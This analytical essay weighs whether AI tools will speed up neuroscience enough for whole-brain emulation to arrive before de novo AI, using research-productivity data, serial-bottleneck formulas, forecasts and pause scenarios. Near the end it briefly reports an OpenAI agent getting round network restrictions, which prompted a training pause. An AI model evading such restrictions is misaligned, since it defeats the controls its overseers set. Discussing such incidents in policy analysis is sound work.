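Another economic objection is that progress takes more and more research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that farming, medicine and chip-making all need increasing effort to keep up the same rate of progress. They estimate that research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years across the American economy. Drug development fits the pattern, with costs that double roughly every nine years, according to OpenAI.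 In The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, says that the large drug companies spend $150–200 billion a year on research and have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years.

When research productivity falls, a tenfold speed-up takes far more than ten times the effort. Suppose the effort needed to make a year's worth of progress doubles after every 13 years' worth. The next 50 years' worth would then take about 250 times this year's effort. Making that progress in five years would take an average of 50 times this year's effort each year, and making 100 years' worth in ten years would take an average of nearly 400 times.

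Amodei's powerful AI might supply that much thinking. McCarty counts more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States. One million AI copies working at ten times human speed would equal 20 times that number, and at a hundred times human speed, 200 times. But Bloom and his co-authors measure effort by research spending, which also pays for animals, chemicals and instruments. If those had to grow in proportion, biologists would need 50 times as many mice and microscopes, and better planning would have to make up for any shortage. The weak-links model raises the same concern.

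### Steps that run side by side and steps that wait

Money can buy more of an experiment at once. A laboratory can grow a hundred dishes of neurons as fast as it grows one, and a larger group can image a preserved brain on more microscopes. Money can't start an experiment whose design depends on a result that hasn't arrived. If a project needs n rounds of experiments, one after another, its length is

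T = n × (w + h/s),

where w is the time in each round that nobody can shorten, h is the time people spend on planning, handling and analysis, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work.

Human neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. A hypothetical project of ten rounds, each with two months for the neurons to mature and four months of human work, would take five years. If AI made the human work instant, the project would take 20 months, a third of the time. A tenfold speed-up would leave six months, enough for only three rounds, so AI would also have to make the other seven unnecessary.

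Running experiments in parallel can sometimes reduce the number of rounds needed. A laboratory choosing between 1,000 known possibilities could test ten at a time, which might take 100 rounds, or test all 1,000 in one round. This works only if researchers can list the possibilities beforehand. When the result shows that the question was wrong, they need another round. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. The cause was a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket, which nobody would have listed as a possibility.

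The table shows how many rounds would fit into ten years if each started as soon as the previous one ended and people's work took no time.

| Step | Duration | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Typical training run for a commercial recommendation model | 3.5 hours | about 25,000 |
| Cloning DNA | up to a week | about 500 |
| Preparing a human brain chemically | several weeks | about 100 |
| Growing human neurons to maturity | one to three months | 40 to 120 |
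| Raising a mouse to the age of the MICrONS animal | 11 weeks | 47 |
| Following a mouse through its life | two to three years | 3 to 5 |
| Clinical trials of a drug | nearly 7.5 years on average | 1 |
| Following a person through life | decades | none |

The cloning time comes from McCarty and the length of trials from OpenAI, while the row for the human brain is based on an assumed five weeks. A hundred rounds would be enough to perfect the chemistry, though researchers would practise on animals first. The largest machine learning models also take months to train, but researchers can test most ideas on small models first.

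Studies of learning and ageing are the hardest to speed up. Studying how synapses change during a month of training takes at least a month. Mapping destroys the brain, so each animal gives only one snapshot. Researchers can replace a series of experiments with a single round by training many animals at once and killing them at different times, but that round still lasts as long as the longest training. Rules that hold for a month might not hold for a lifetime of learning. To check that in mice, researchers could run at most five lifelong experiments in a decade, one after another.

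Some of these durations can be shortened. McCarty notes that *E. coli*, which laboratories use to copy DNA, divides every 20 minutes, while a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides in under ten. Switching to the faster bacterium could save a day or two per experiment. No such replacement exists for mice, which have to grow up, or for human neurons.

### Tools that replace the waiting

Supporters of Amodei's view reply that better tools can remove a slow step entirely. Their best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its genetic sequence. Biologists used to find the shape by growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays off them, which could take months or years and often failed. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, Financial Express reports, which no amount of spending on crystals could have achieved. For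 many purposes, the prediction is good enough to replace the experiment.

The same may be happening with antibodies. Laboratories usually get them by injecting an animal and waiting for its immune system to respond. In SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs an AI drug company, says that designing antibodies from scratch went from low success rates to industrial use in two years.

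The worm *C. elegans* is the counterexample. Its wiring map dates from 1986, and Schons estimates that a single chip from that decade could have simulated about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Yet there is still no good model of the worm's brain, because researchers have lacked the measurements needed to set the model's parameters, and simulation alone can't provide them.

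AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years, and its prediction for a protein applies to everyone who has that protein. No comparable collection exists for brains. If researchers build one, it might one day yield rules about how neurons of a given type behave, and those rules could replace many recordings. The wiring of a particular person's brain can't be worked out from other people's brains, so researchers will have to scan it.

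Schons gives a more hopeful example in connectomics. He now thinks researchers could map a whole mouse brain in five years for $100 million, instead of up to 17 years. That would be up to 3.4 times faster, if the project goes to plan. He credits one AI tool, PATHFINDER, and two tools invented in the lab, expansion microscopy and protein barcodes. This supports Amodei's claim that a few new tools drive progress, but AI that only analyses images can produce just one of these three.

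### Forecasts and their record

Company leaders have made most of the prominent forecasts about biology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AI could reduce a decade of drug discovery to weeks and that cures for all diseases might arrive within ten years, according to Financial Express. Ricks thinks Amodei's version would be amazing but is unlikely. The executives on both sides have money at stake, and they are partly forecasting different things, since a candidate drug could be discovered in weeks and still take years to test. Kalinic cites a user on X who calculated that the 20 most recently approved drugs had taken 14 years on average from the first human test to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in November 2026 would be approved in 2040, four years after Amodei's deadline. The process can be faster, as it was for COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months,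 but they worked unusually well and governments treated them as an emergency.

Forecasts for AI research are easier to check because companies can measure parts of it. METR estimated roughly a doubling for Anthropic. Nobody has published a similar measurement for biology, and Amodei's remark to STAT suggests that any gain so far is well short of tenfold. A fair comparison of the two fields' expectations would need a survey that asks biologists and AI researchers the same question, such as how many times sooner their field will reach a fixed goal, but none appears to exist.

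Shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record. Economists and machine learning specialists expected AI to speed up the developers in METR's first trial, but it slowed them down. Hong and colleagues overestimated how often novices would succeed at laboratory work, with or without AI. Stevenson and Kording's prediction about neural recording, which extended a five-decade trend, was only slightly too cautious.

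In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in detail, said that a model of a human brain could be built within ten years. Seventeen years later, no one has built a faithful model of even a mouse brain. Markram's plan didn't rely on the kind of AI Amodei describes, so its failure doesn't refute Amodei. But the plan failed partly because researchers didn't have the measurements that McCarty says biology still lacks.

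Amodei's 2024 forecast is hard to score because its prediction about biology applies only after powerful AI arrives, which he said could happen as early as 2026 or much later. The November forecast has a deadline of the end of 2036, and the treatments it depends on would have to be in human trials by about 2030.

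## What the two rates mean for an emulation-first strategy

Amodei's forecast is only about biology. Whether a human emulation can arrive before de novo AI reaches general human-level ability also depends on how fast AI research moves and how much work each project has left.

### The condition for the order to change

Remaining work is easiest to compare in unassisted years, meaning the time a project would take if researchers had no AI tools. If emulation has T_E such years left and de novo AI has T_A, and the tools make the two projects s_E and s_A times faster overall, emulation comes first only if

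s_E / s_A > T_E / T_A.

Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is about 22 years away. If de novo AI needs 8 years, a figure chosen only for illustration, emulation research would have to speed up more than 2.75 times (22/8) as much as AI research for emulation to arrive first. If both sped up threefold, the gap would shrink from 14 years to less than 5, but AI would still arrive first.

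METR's figures imply that AI tools have made AI research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If the whole field sped up that much, de novo AI would arrive after 4.7 years, and emulation research would have to proceed nearly five times as fast as it would unaided to keep up.

Published forecasts are an unreliable source of unassisted years, because forecasters usually count on some help from AI. If Schons assumed an overall speed-up of 1.5, his 22 years would be 33 unassisted years, and the required ratio would rise to 4.1. If the 8 years for de novo AI already assumed a doubling, they would be 16 unassisted years, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. The two errors cancel only if both forecasts assume the same speed-up.

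### Speed-ups that grow over time

The tools will probably keep improving, in which case the condition applies to average speed-ups. If de novo AI arrives after t years, AI research will have done T_A unassisted years of work, which equals t times its average speed-up. Emulation research will have done t times its own average, and will have finished only if that is at least T_E. Emulation therefore comes first only if its average speed-up over those t years, divided by that of AI research, exceeds T_E/T_A. Gains that reach neuroscience after de novo AI arrives cannot change the order.

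If a speed-up starts at 1 and doubles every d years, a project with T unassisted years left takes

d × log₂(1 + 0.693 × T/d)

calendar years. The table applies this to the 22 and 8 years.

| Emulation's speed-up | AI research's speed-up | De novo AI arrives after | Emulation arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 years | 22 years |
| Doubles every 4 years | Doubles every 4 years | 5.0 | 9.1 |
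| Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 2 years | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Doubles every 4 years | Doubles every 2 years | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Doubles once in 2 years, then stops | Doubles every 2 years | 3.8 | 11.6 |

Shared growth narrows the gap more than a shared one-off gain would, because the longer project does more of its work with the better tools, but it never reverses the order. Even if emulation's speed-up doubled twice as often as AI's, emulation would finish a couple of months too late. The last row is probably the most realistic for neuroscience, where slow steps limit the gain. Computing power also limits the gain in AI research, but that research may reach its goal before it hits the limit.

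### Schedules for emulation

The first of Schons's three stages is a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's. He thinks researchers could build a well-tested emulation of one in three to eight years, probably for around $100 million. If that succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Those 20 to 50 extra years would raise T_E from 22 years to between 42 and 72, and the required ratio from 2.75 to between 5 and 9.

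The human budget also depends on prices falling. Schons estimates that at today's prices for microscopes and storage, the wiring map of the first human brain alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his figure for the whole emulation.

Schons expects AI to bring extraordinary gains in some places but doubts that they will multiply along a chain of dozens of interdependent steps. One reason is Amdahl's law, and another is that any step can fail. If an attempt has 20 steps and each works 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of attempts will get through all of them. If AI raised ten of the steps to 99 per cent, 54 per cent would get through. A laboratory would then need about a third fewer attempts, which is useful but far short of a tenfold gain. He also says that much of the skill takes years of hands-on training, and that a new discovery could lengthen the list of things to measure,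 for instance if modellers turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron.

The 2026 memo that put the chemical preparation of a human brain at several weeks or more gives a different estimate, counted from the day general AI exists. The author assumes that AI does all the thinking, tracing and proofreading, which leaves three physical stages. Researchers would first learn how neurons change with experience, from simulations or from cultured neurons that take one to three months to mature. They would then test the whole procedure on at least one mouse, and then scan a person. The author gets about six months if simulations mostly work, nothing fails and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but thinks more than twelve months is more realistic. Amodei doubts that even five to ten years of powerful AI would be enough, partly because he also counts social obstacles.

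There are reasons to be cautious about the memo's numbers. Its author wrote the main text with Claude Opus 4.6 and says Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain most of the cost and hardware calculations. The main text also describes a four-year scan of a whole mouse brain as if it had happened, but the scan is a projection by Zanichelli and colleagues. The plan for a one-year human scan relies on 16,000 light microscopes, each about 56 times as fast as the one the LICONN team used. Microscopes that fast exist, but their images are not yet sharp enough to trace every neuron. The order of the stages is more convincing than their lengths, because scanning destroys the brain and nobody would want to try it first on a person.

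### Spillover from neuroscience to AI

The calculation so far treats the two projects as separate, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, thinks they are linked. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he writes that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He expects a crude version, with a distorted human-like mind, to come before a faithful one. Even before the crude version, he thinks, the work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, which borrows elements from the brain without reproducing it. He dislikes the neuromorphic route because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

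How much spillover the strategy can bear follows from the same figures. Suppose that a special effort does x unassisted years of emulation work in advance, and that each of those years also saves AI developers k years. Emulation then comes first, with equal speed-ups, if 22 − x is smaller than 8 − kx, or

x > 14 / (1 − k).

With no spillover to AI, the effort must save 14 years to put emulation ahead. If each year of progress on emulation also saves AI developers 0.1 years (k = 0.1), the effort must save nearly 16. At k = 8/22, or about 0.36, it would have to do all 22 years of the work itself. So if a year of progress on emulation saves AI developers more than about four months, no such effort can put emulation ahead of AI.

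Critics who consider emulation research harmful on balance believe its spillover into AI would be large. They argue that a computer can acquire some of the brain's abilities long before it has all of them, because some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and copy than others. In their view, a project that had solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would have produced parts useful to AI developers but no trustworthy emulation. Training a network to fill the gaps would make this worse, since it would add abilities without making the result more human. The critics also doubt that such a large project could keep its partial results secret for the years it would need.

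One reply is that AI companies are improving their models quickly without any help from the brain. The appendix to the 2026 memo makes a rough attempt to measure this. It sorts 20 major ideas in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience, and finds that neuroscience contributed directly to two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network used for images. From this and from spending figures, it estimates that neuroscience supplies about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and that spending $100 million on emulation would bring general AI forward by about a day. Claude did much of this work, and the 3 per cent is a judgement. But even if the one-day estimate were a hundred times too low, $100 million, which is several years of the field's present funding, would bring AI forward by three months. On those numbers k is below 0.36.

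The historical record is weaker evidence about an emulation project that was nearly finished. Neuroscience has mostly given AI developers loose ideas, whereas a working model of a monkey's cortex would be a program they could enlarge and train further. Spillover from emulation to AI is probably small now, when the best models of mouse visual cortex explain a modest part of its activity, and would grow as emulation approached success. This counts against the strategy because the last years of the race decide its outcome.

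Eth thinks the coupling can favour emulation. He distinguishes general principles of the brain, which are enough for neuromorphic AI, from the fine detail that emulation requires. He argues that emulation probably depends on nanoscale neural probes, devices that could observe activity inside synapses in a living brain, and that these probes would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. They would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to de novo AI. But he expects the two brain-based routes to finish close together and de novo AI to finish at a quite different time. A gain of a few years would therefore be more likely to put emulation ahead of neuromorphic AI than to put neuromorphic AI ahead of de novo AI.

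Nobody has built probes that do this at scale. Today's AI tools are best at finding patterns in existing data, which helps researchers extract principles more than it helps them measure detail, so the tools probably speed up neuromorphic AI more than emulation.

### The case for hedging

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) defends work on emulation in case de novo AI is much further away than it looks. Koene works at Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation. He builds on Leopold Aschenbrenner's point in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI developers are using up gains they can make only once. Spending on a training cluster can rise from millions of dollars to perhaps a trillion, but hardly further, and chips can become specialised for AI only once. If these gains don't produce general AI within about a decade, progress will slow.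 Koene argues that developers would then need new ideas, which might have to come from the brain.

This scenario raises T_A. If de novo AI needed 30 unassisted years, the required ratio would be 22/30, or 0.73, and emulation could come first even if AI tools helped it somewhat less than they helped AI research. This is a good reason not to drop the field entirely. Koene wrote that a few years would show whether the scenario was coming true, and two years later METR's estimate for Anthropic points to faster progress rather than slower.

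His hedge also differs from the emulation-first strategy in purpose. He wants insights from the brain to help build general AI if the present approach stalls, which is the spillover that Bostrom fears. He prefers work on whole brains to ordinary neuroscience because he thinks the important lesson may be how different regions combine their methods. An AI company could use that lesson without emulating anyone.

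### Wiring maps without emulation

One AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work supports connectomics even though he expects general AI to arrive before emulation. He divides the brain into parts that learn, chiefly the cortex, and parts that supply innate drives, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, so that people who build brain-like AI know how to give it something like compassion. Most researchers with a talent for algorithms now study the learning parts.

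He thinks wiring maps would favour the right side. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned and reveals little about how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits, each with its own job, and a map would show scientists which ones deserve careful study. In 2023 he thought it "not crazy to hope" for complete human maps in the 2030s.

A software engineer who works on such maps replied that mapping a whole mouse brain in about a decade was already somewhat optimistic, and that larger brains would probably take decades. Critics of emulation object that funders have backed harmful projects before that they believed were safe, and that mapping a whole brain means mapping the cortex too. The researcher answers that each project has to be judged on its own argument, and that many thousands of small studies have already published most of what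 a map would reveal about the cortex.

A gap between the two rates hurts his case less than it hurts the emulation-first strategy, because the hypothalamus and brainstem are a small part of the brain and researchers could map them long before they could emulate anything. They would still need experiments on living animals to find out what each circuit does, and the knowledge would have to reach AI developers while they were still choosing how to build their systems. The knowledge would also be most useful for AI that learns as the brain does, which today's leading models don't closely resemble.

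### What an early emulation would be worth

Winning the race matters only if the first emulations can do what the strategy requires. Schons expects them to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to model a whole one. Salamon's argument for safety depends on copying a particular person whose values are known. The relevant T_E is therefore the time needed to emulate such a person, which is longer than the T_E in Schons's schedule.

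Salamon also counted on speed. In her example, a four-year lead at a thousand times human speed gives four thousand years of thinking. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost around $40,000 an hour to run and reach at most about five times human speed, at which Salamon's lead would give twenty years. A detailed model has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must exchange results before the next update. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish within 10 microseconds, but the memo estimates that the calculation alone takes about 11. At a hundred times, a single exchange of messages between chips would use up all the time available. Better chips or simpler neuron models could raise the limit, and Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically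 run a thousand times faster than people, but the first ones would have to run on the hardware that exists when they arrive.

The two sides also disagree about small errors. Eth thinks an emulation could tolerate them because the brain itself is robust, and that psychologists could screen one for antisocial tendencies. The memo notes that sedatives, lack of sleep and single genes alter memory and mood, and raises the concern that an upload would be "effectively drunk or insane". Both can be right, because moment-to-moment processing may survive damage better than learning does. People who lose brain tissue often go on thinking and speaking, but the rules by which synapses change seem more delicate. An emulation could then pass an interview but drift over the following months, when it would be doing safety research.

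The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* summarises a further difficulty raised by Bostrom. De novo AI would probably become more powerful than emulations in the end, so a world that gets emulations first still faces a second dangerous transition, while a world that gets de novo AI first faces only one. He allows that the second transition might be gentler, since fast emulations would be available to manage it. He also allows that emulation looks better to someone who doubts that ordinary humans can solve the control problem, which is how to keep a much more capable AI safe. Eth takes this side, arguing that if a team of fast, carefully chosen emulations couldn't build de novo AI safely, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it.

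According to the same guide, Bostrom also thinks promoting emulation makes more sense if the two technologies are likely to arrive close together (T_E/T_A near 1), because a push could then change the order. With 22 years against 8, the ratio is 2.75, so his test counts against the strategy.

### More money

The memo's author guesses that emulation receives some tens of millions of dollars a year, so a billion would equal 10 to 50 years of current funding. Even Schons's figure of tens of billions for a human emulation is small compared with the hundreds of billions a year now going into AI.

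More money shortens only the work that can be divided among teams or machines. Suppose that 16 of the 22 years emulation would take unassisted can be divided this way, and the other 6 consist of steps that must be done in sequence. Ten times the capacity would cut the total to 7.6 years, just ahead of de novo AI at 8. But if AI research goes 1.7 times as fast, de novo AI would arrive after 4.7 years, while emulation would still take at least 6 on any budget. The split between 16 and 6 is invented, but Schons's plan gives some indication of the real one. It starts with a small brain because the results determine what to measure in a mouse, and that stage alone takes three to eight years. A crash programme could start building microscopes for the mouse before the fly was finished, but it might build the wrong ones.

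### AI tools directed at neuroscience

Governments or AI companies could also give neuroscientists the best tools, plenty of computing power and engineers to adapt the tools. Eth favours this sort of help over attempts to slow AI down, because fewer people work on the safer technologies, so extra help makes a bigger difference.

To match AI research at 1.7 times its unassisted pace, emulation research would need a speed-up of about 4.7. By Amdahl's law, if tools made some steps instant and didn't speed up the rest, the instant steps would have to be ones that had taken 79 per cent of the project's time. The best-case projection for mapping a mouse brain, in which software removes nearly all the proofreading, gives a speed-up of only 2.4, and software can remove less of the work of recording living brains. Choosing experiments better could increase the speed-up by reducing the number of animals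 and failed attempts, but nobody has measured by how much.

If AI researchers gained nothing from the tools, the target would fall to 2.75, and the tools would have to cover 64 per cent of the time. But AI companies own the tools and have the strongest reasons to use them on their own research, and giving the tools to neuroscience would not prevent this.

### A pause in AI training

A pause could provide the missing half. Suppose that developers stop training more capable models for P years, while neuroscientists go on using the existing ones. Emulation then comes first if

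P > T_E/s_E − T_A/s_A.

The table uses the 22 and 8 years of unassisted work and assumes that AI research goes 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI tools whenever it isn't paused.

| Emulation's speed-up with existing tools | Pause needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 17.3 years |
| 1.5 | 10.0 years |
| 2.4 (as in the best case for a mouse map) | 4.5 years |
| 4 | 0.8 years |

Halting improvements to AI tools would slow neuroscience less than it would slow AI research. Jones's model suggests that better performance on tasks AI can already do adds little in a field where most tasks need people or animals. Neuroscientists would mainly miss out on later models that might have taken over new kinds of tasks.

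These figures assume that AI research stops completely, and a ban on large training runs would not achieve that. Researchers could still use small models to look for better algorithms. If they kept up half their normal pace, the 4.5 years would become nearly nine. If they kept up more than about 51 per cent of that pace, no pause would be long enough, because de novo AI would arrive during it.

The pauses of 2026 were far shorter and had other purposes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt to the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned run, which it lifted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it suspended some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The whole industry would have to halt for two weeks more than a hundred times to make up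 4.5 years. Each company also stopped only part of its work, while its competitors carried on.

They do show that companies will stop training when their own systems alarm them, but companies may also suspend use of the tools. After one of its agents got round network restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would suspend both training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Neuroscientists with access only to public models would hardly have noticed. In a longer pause, though, regulators would have to decide that a model was too dangerous to improve but safe enough to run a laboratory's analysis in order to keep the tools available.

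The 2026 memo's author considers a pause that begins later, once general AI exists. Emulation would then have lost the race as defined here, but it might still arrive before AI far beyond human ability, and the pause would need to last only about a year instead of several. The author uses this case to ask what money spent now would achieve, and estimates that $100 million would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, because general AI would soon redo most of the work. Suppose that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and that emulation takes 12 months. Finishing 0.3 months earlier then raises the chance of finishing in time by about

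0.3 × h × e^(−12h).

This is at most 0.9 per cent, when h is 1/12. The result depends heavily on the 0.3 months, which is a guess, and on a pause that the author thinks is unlikely to happen. The later pause also relies on general AI to do the neuroscience, so people would have to trust that AI before they had the emulations that were supposed to make it safe.
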